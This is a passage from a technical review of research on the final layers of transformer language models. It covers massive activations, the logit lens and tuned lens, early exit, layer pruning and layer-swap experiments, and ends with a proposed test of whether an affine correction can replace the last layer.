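The last layers also have to remove the massive activations that early layers wrote at the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Llama2-7B these values begin to shrink only around the 30th of the model's 32 layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or a few late steps, which they call step-down blocks, cancel the activations by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign into the same dimensions. For example, a late step cancels an activation of 2,600 by adding about −2,600.

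Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the length of whole vectors instead. In the last 15 per cent of the layers, the first token's vector stopped growing or shrank while the other tokens' vectors grew sharply. The first token's vector went from more than 1,000 times as long as the others to less than 10 times. They stress that models tend to lengthen the other vectors more than they shorten the first one. This is hard to reconcile with complete cancellation of the massive activations, which make up nearly all of the first vector's length, so removing them would shorten it greatly. Models probably differ in how much of these activations they cancel.

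Shi and colleagues, however, saw massive activations reappear at the first token in the last two layers, and they don't explain why. So fading may not be the final step in every model.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the fading. It lets the other tokens' vectors take up more of the model's capacity. It also coincides with attention heads shifting from the first token to the current or previous one, especially in models with rotary encoding. More even vector lengths probably also make the unembedding more numerically stable.

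The final normalization gives a more specific reason. If a massive activation of 3,000 reached it in a direction that the unembedding ignores, the ignored part in the earlier example would be 3,000 long instead of 3, and the logits of 2, 1 and 0 would shrink about 600-fold. The prediction would be almost flat, as if an entropy neuron had activated very strongly. Stolfo and colleagues cite earlier work linking the ignored directions to attention sinks, so the comparison may be more than an analogy. If the massive activation lay in a direction that the unembedding does use, the same few tokens would get the highest scores in every text.

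But the normalization handles each token's vector separately, so a massive activation at the first token can spoil only the prediction of the second token. In a model that always begins with a start-of-text token, that prediction is the same for every text. The fading of massive activations matters more in Qwen3-4B, where an ordinary word comes first, and in Llama2-7B, where the first full stop can also carry a massive activation and the word after it depends on all the preceding text.

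An extra 8 nats at one position in a text of 4,096 tokens raises the average loss by just 0.002 nats. If the last layer only failed to cancel the massive activation, most predictions would be unaffected, so this can't explain a collapse across the whole text. The same failure could do more harm a few layers earlier, because the sink would persist into later attention steps, when it has normally begun to disappear.

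Removing normalization from GPT-2 Medium gave indirect evidence that large first-token vectors need a divisor that adapts to them. In the original model, the length of the first token's vector grew from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. Baroni and colleagues found that it stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout the version without normalization. They saw the same change whether or not their fine-tuning penalized uneven vector lengths at the end of the network. Most of the attention sinks survived without the very long vector, as the share of heads that used the first token as a sink fell only from 55 to 45 per cent.

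Massive activations can also develop when the residual stream doesn't have to serve as both a workspace and the final answer. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) showed this in a model with two streams. Layers could freely overwrite one stream but could only add to the other, and the unembedding used only the add-only stream.

None of these experiments stops the fading in an otherwise intact model. The deletions by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues target the layers where massive activations emerge. A direct test would delete only the opposite-signed values that the step-down blocks write at the first token, leaving the other tokens' vectors unchanged, and measure the loss at the first position separately from the loss everywhere else. A deletion in the last layer can change only the prediction at the first position. If an earlier deletion raises the loss throughout the text,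 later attention steps must depend on the fading.

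## Whether the last layer is indispensable

Skipping the last layer gives the same probabilities as applying the logit lens to that layer's input. If these probabilities are poor, the last layer may compute something that the rest of the network can't. But if its input only has the wrong scale or coordinates, one small correction, fitted once and applied at every token, should restore the model's performance without the last layer.

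### Translating the vector before the unembedding

The tuned lens is a correction of this kind. For each layer, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* trains an affine map Ah + b, where A is a matrix and b is a vector, and passes its output instead of h to the final normalization and unembedding. The vector b makes up for the average of what the remaining layers would have added, and A makes up for how the residual stream's coordinates drift with depth.

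The model's weights stay fixed during training. The map starts as the identity, which leaves h unchanged, and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Its target is the intact model's final prediction rather than the actual next token, so training doesn't reward the map for adding information about the text that the model lacks.

For GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-NeoX-20B and Meta's OPT models, the tuned lens leaves out the last layer, so the perplexity from its final translator shows how well an affine map can replace that layer. Perplexity was much lower under the tuned lens than under the logit lens, and it fell smoothly with depth towards the full model's perplexity. The results are given only as curves, so the size of the remaining gap in the layers just before the end is unclear.

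The clearest published figure is for GPT-Neo-2.7B, another EleutherAI model. The same team averaged the probability of each vocabulary token over all positions, both for the logit lens at each layer and for the model's final output. The KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits (2.8 to 3.5 nats) for most layers. The same measure gives only 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared, which have 160 million and 12 billion parameters. The tuned lens greatly reduced this bias.

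For GPT-Neo, the logit lens was badly biased even though it kept the real last layer and ran it on the intermediate vector. Keeping the last layer therefore doesn't help much when its input is wrong. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens beat the logit lens both with and without the last layer.

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, used a simpler method. They ran linear regression on vectors from 9,000 Wikipedia sentences to find the matrix that best mapped the vector at one depth to the vector at a later depth. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, applying the matrix raised top-1 agreement with the final prediction by more than 20 per cent until about layer 44, after which the unmapped vectors caught up. In the first ten layers of BERT, the unmapped vectors almost never gave the right token, while the mapped vectors did so in 8 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the layer and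 on how many top candidates counted as a match.

These results favour the idea that much of the difference is a matter of coordinates, but a matrix can do more than change coordinates. Suppose one direction in the stream means "a capital city comes next" and another means "France". A matrix that turns the first into a higher score for every capital, and the second into a higher score for every French word, would make "Paris" the top token. The matrix would then be doing part of the prediction, even though it is linear. It isn't tiny either, with d² weights, where d is the width of the stream, compared with about 12d² in a layer of a GPT-2 or Pythia model.

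*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) uses a much smaller map, which compresses the vector to one hundredth of the stream's width and then expands it again. For GPT-2 XL, the compressed vector has 16 numbers, and the map has 51,200 weights instead of 2.56 million. If such a narrow map could replace the last layer without much loss, that would be better evidence that the layer does something simple.

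A fixed change of coordinates should also work on any kind of text. Yom Din and colleagues tested this by fitting maps on Wikipedia and applying them to news articles, and the reverse. In GPT-2 Medium, top-1 agreement fell by 5.5 per cent in one direction and 8 per cent in the other, averaged over layers. They consider this good generalization, and it is fairly good, but part of what the GPT-2 maps learned was specific to the kind of text.

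In Pythia 410M, the tuned lens, a fitted map, relied largely on the same features as the later layers rather than finding its own route to the answer. Researchers found the directions at layer 18 that most influenced the lens, removed each from the model's own vectors, and measured the effect on the final prediction. The directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model's prediction had a rank correlation of 0.89.

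### Stopping before the last layer

If the vector is often readable before the last layer, a model could save computation by stopping there, which is called early exit. Yom Din and colleagues stopped the model when the gap between the two highest probabilities was large enough, with a threshold that changed along the text. For 95 per cent top-1 agreement, GPT-2 Medium could skip an average of 3.3 of its 24 layers with the fitted maps and 1.4 without them. BERT-Large could skip 4.8 with the maps and 3.5 without.

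For many tokens, GPT-2 Medium's last layer doesn't change the top choice, even without a correction. But the early-stopping rule skips the last layers only where the prediction is already confident, so it still runs them where they are most likely to matter.

Some models are trained to exit early. LayerSkip randomly skips layers during training, which helps make predictions from intermediate layers usable for early exit at inference. A transformer trained this way doesn't need its last layer for every token. This isn't evidence that an ordinary model can do without its last layer, because the training changes both the intermediate vectors and the layers that produce them.

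Early exit is also a way to draft text for self-speculative decoding, in which a shortened version of a model proposes several tokens and the full model checks them in one pass. The full model rejects bad proposals, so skipping the wrong layer slows decoding but shouldn't change the output. *ConfLayers* (Amer, Das and Kurdahi, 2026) describes several such methods. Kangaroo drafts with a fixed number of early layers, so it leaves out the last layer. SWIFT chooses which layers to skip while the model runs.

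ConfLayers skips 40 to 60 per cent of the layers. It passes the output of each layer's attention and feed-forward steps through the unembedding, uses the entropy of the result to measure confidence, and skips a layer whose confidence is well below that of its neighbours. The rule also applies to the first and last layers, though in practice it may often keep the last one, since provisional predictions tend to become more confident near the output.

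Amer and colleagues compared the speed of their method, ConfLayers, with SWIFT and with DEL, which adjusts its exit depth during generation. On four Llama models, averaged over four tasks each, DEL ran at 0.75 to 0.93 times the speed of ordinary generation, SWIFT at 1.03 to 1.24 times, and ConfLayers at 1.11 to 1.35 times. These results are consistent with the idea that removing all the final layers harms ordinary Llama models more than removing a selection of layers. But speed also depends on each method's overhead, so the comparison is weak evidence about the last layer.

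### Why pruning methods keep the last layer

Pruning methods remove layers permanently, so their designers have to decide whether to keep the last one. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) measured the angle between the vectors entering and leaving each block of layers, using the last token of each text, and removed the block with the smallest angle. They then briefly fine-tuned the shortened model to "heal" it.

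In most of the seven models tested in "The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers", the deeper blocks of layers had the smallest angles between their input and output representations, but blocks containing the last layer had the largest or nearly the largest. "The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" concludes that "one should never drop the final layer", though it notes exceptions, such as Phi-2 and the largest blocks in Llama-2-7B, where the last few layers all seemed important.

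They therefore also tried a simpler rule, which keeps the last layer and removes the layers just before it. To remove 20 layers from the 80-layer Llama-2-70B, for example, the rule deletes layers 59 to 78 and keeps layer 79. The advice to keep the last layer is based on how far that layer turns the vector. This doesn't establish that the layer's work is irreplaceable, because a large turn can come from a change of coordinates as easily as from the selection of a token.

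Before fine-tuning, the simpler rule made the loss of Llama-2-70B rise very quickly, even when few layers were removed and the last layer was kept. After fine-tuning, the results were about as good as those of the similarity method. Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that fine-tuning repairs the mismatch at the cut and doesn't teach the model new knowledge. The last layer had apparently been receiving input it couldn't use. However, the fine-tuning used 164 or 328 million tokens, which is enough for the remaining layers to take over some of the lost work as well.

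More recent pruning studies have had more varied results. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) removed blocks of consecutive layers from Llama-3-70B, which kept 95.34 per cent of its average benchmark performance with 20 per cent of the model removed and 91.24 per cent with 30 per cent removed. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time from three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on harder tasks, namely solving school maths problems, writing code and summarizing articles. Removing certain single layers sharply reduced performance in maths and coding, and the position of those layers differed between models and tasks.

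A rule about the last layer based on multiple-choice tests may fail when a model has to write a long answer. When Garcia removed the last layer of Qwen3-8B, the loss rose by about 0.54 nats, which is a lot for one layer but far from a collapse. Garcia didn't test whether a fitted map would recover the added loss.

### Additions that later layers hardly use

Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B and found that a late layer can matter to the output even if later layers hardly use what it adds, because its addition still contributes directly to the final vector. If the addition raises one token's logit by 1, it multiplies that token's odds against every other token by about 2.7.

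Csordás and colleagues also tested whether late layers help with later tokens. They skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the change after that position. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. From about the midpoint on, the logit lens prediction moved steadily closer to the final one, measured by KL divergence and by overlap in the top five tokens. They conclude that the second half mainly refines next-token probabilities.

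The size of each layer's addition relative to the residual stream dropped sharply around the middle of the model and grew again in the last few layers. So if "refines" suggests small changes, it fits most of the second half but not the end. The last few layers could be doing more selection than the layers before them, or moving the vector into the unembedding's coordinates. We can't tell which from the size alone.

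Another experiment suggests that the refinement comes partly from what models have to predict. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems. Some models had to predict the question as well as the answer, while those that predicted only the answer used more of their layers to work it out. A question is hard to predict, so a model that must predict it probably uses some of its capacity to spread probability over many plausible tokens.

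### Why GPT-2 tolerates the last-layer swap

Swapping the last layer with its neighbour ruins Pythia but leaves GPT-2 largely intact, which suggests that the last layer doesn't do the same irreplaceable job in every model. The possible causes Lad and colleagues list include dropout, smaller layers, the number of layers, and structural differences such as Pythia's parallel attention and feed-forward steps. They tested none of these separately and say that their study doesn't identify the cause.

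Neither smaller layers nor the number of layers can be the whole explanation. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M both have 24 layers and a stream 1,024 numbers wide, so each of their layers has about 12.6 million weights. Pythia 410M's layers are also smaller than those of GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. Yet the swap was catastrophic in Pythia and not in GPT-2.

Another candidate explanation is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. Lad and colleagues mention this only to explain why attention's output grows in GPT-2's last layer, but it could plausibly help explain the swap too, because a shared matrix ties the coordinates at the start of the network to those at the end. The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2, which suggests that GPT-2's late vectors are already close to the form the unembedding needs.

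But a shared matrix doesn't guarantee this. BLOOM and the OPT models also share the matrix, yet the logit lens does badly on BLOOM and on OPT 125M, the smallest OPT model. In more than half of the layers of these two models, the lens's top prediction is often the input token, as one would expect if much of the embedding is still in the stream. A model also doesn't need a shared matrix to tolerate the swap. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, but it tolerated a swap of its last two layers in Garcia's small test. If Meta trained that model without dropout, as is common for recent models, dropout isn't necessary either.

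Garcia estimated that the last layer of Pythia 410M was far more sensitive to its input than that of GPT-2 Medium. Swapping the last layer with its neighbour removes the neighbour's addition from its input, which could therefore change the last layer's own addition much more in Pythia. The estimates don't explain why training produced this difference.

This would damage a swapped model but not one that skips the last layer, because a skipped layer doesn't run. The evidence on skips conflicts. In the tuned-lens deletions on Pythia 6.9B, skipping the last layer hardly raised perplexity, but Lad and colleagues write that removing it breaks the model just as moving it does. They also tested Pythia 6.9B, and both teams used text from the Pile. The choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement, since nearly flat predictions would raise perplexity too. If the skip is harmless, Pythia 6.9B collapses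 after a swap because its last two layers run on unfamiliar input, not because it loses the last layer's computation.

Training new versions of Garcia's small from-scratch models, each with one change, would separate the possible causes. The change could be to dropout, to whether the embedding and unembedding share a matrix, or to whether the attention and feed-forward steps run in parallel. Skipping and swapping the last layer in each version would show which of these choices matters.

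### Three measures, three verdicts

Whether a model can do without its last layer also depends on what it has to do well. When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from Llama-2-70B and fine-tuned the shortened models, accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed flat until 40 to 50 per cent of the layers were gone, then dropped to chance. The loss rose slowly and smoothly, even with up to 80 per cent of the layers removed. Performance on school maths and a test of common sense started to fall as soon as any layers were missing.

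Csordás and colleagues measured changes in the output by the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities, which can also mislead because it depends mostly on the likeliest tokens. If a token's probability drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the distance changes by at most about 0.01, but the loss rises by 4.6 nats whenever that token comes next. They argue that only the top few probabilities matter for most practical tasks, and that it therefore seems wasteful for a model to spend half its layers on matching the whole distribution. By that standard, some late layers could be removed. A model that has to give accurate probabilities, for instance to estimate how likely a text is, may still need them.

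Surprisal distinguishes a near-tie from a serious mistake, which top-1 agreement does not. Yom Din and colleagues measured it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the intact model assigns to the altered model's top token. If the intact model assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.40 and 0.39, choosing the second has a surprisal of 0.94 nats, barely more than the 0.92 for the first. If the altered model chooses a token to which the intact model assigns a probability of 0.001, the surprisal is 6.9 nats.

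The last layers may also matter more for calibration than for which token ranks first. Lad and colleagues found that in some Pythia models the entropy of the provisional predictions rises in the final layers, as if those layers were reducing overconfidence. Without the last layer, such a model might still rank the same tokens first but assign them too much probability. Stolfo and colleagues' entropy neurons are one mechanism that could cause the rise in entropy.

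When *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* gave models prompts with wrong example answers, the provisional prediction at some intermediate layer was more accurate than the final output in most of the models and tasks. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy peaked 40 to 45 per cent of the way through the network and fell to the level of guessing by the end. The later layers had carried the pattern of wrong examples into the answer, which can be a good prediction of the text even when it answers the question incorrectly.

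Explanations of a model's answers can change too. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed attention steps from Llama-2 and measured how much the probability of an answer falls without the words that an explanation marks as important. On a sentiment test, this score rose from 0.108 to 0.233 with four attention steps removed, then fell to −0.012 with 12 removed. These changes did not necessarily follow the drops in accuracy. The study removed attention steps rather than whole layers, but its results suggest that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a shortened model.

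### Skipping the layer and fitting a correction

A direct test would skip the last layer, fit corrections of increasing size, and report top-1 agreement, loss and calibration error for each. The table gives the number of fitted values in each correction for a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide, as in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M.

| Correction after skipping the last layer | Fitted values | What it can repair |
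|---|---|---|
| One factor that multiplies all logits | 1 | Loss and calibration, but never the top choice |
| One constant vector added to the stream | 1,024 | All three measures, if the layer mainly adds the same thing everywhere |
| A map through a 10-number bottleneck, added to the stream | 20,480 | All three, if only a few directions need to change |
| A full affine map | About 1.05 million | All three, if the layer's work is roughly linear at each token |
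| The original layer, for comparison | About 12.6 million | – |

The single factor has to multiply the logits, because the final normalization cancels any factor that multiplies the whole vector. The experimenter should fit every correction to the intact model's predictions, as the tuned lens does, and then test it on a different kind of text. Otherwise, a correction that works only on the kind of text it was fitted to could be mistaken for a general change of coordinates.

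If the single factor restored all three measures, the last layer would mostly be setting the model's confidence. If only the affine map did, the layer would be doing more than changing the scale, but an affine map could still do its work. A large remaining gap would mean that the layer does something no affine map at a single token can do, such as drawing on earlier tokens or combining features non-linearly. Partial results should also be useful. In Qwen3-8B, where skipping the layer leaves a gap of 0.54 nats, a map that reduced the gap to 0.05 would have closed about nine tenths of it.

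GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M would be the best pair to start with, because they match in depth and width but respond differently to the swap. Repeating the fits after swapping the last two layers would also help explain the difference. If an affine map could repair Pythia after a skip but not after a swap, the swapped layers would be damaging information that was intact in the vector before they ran.
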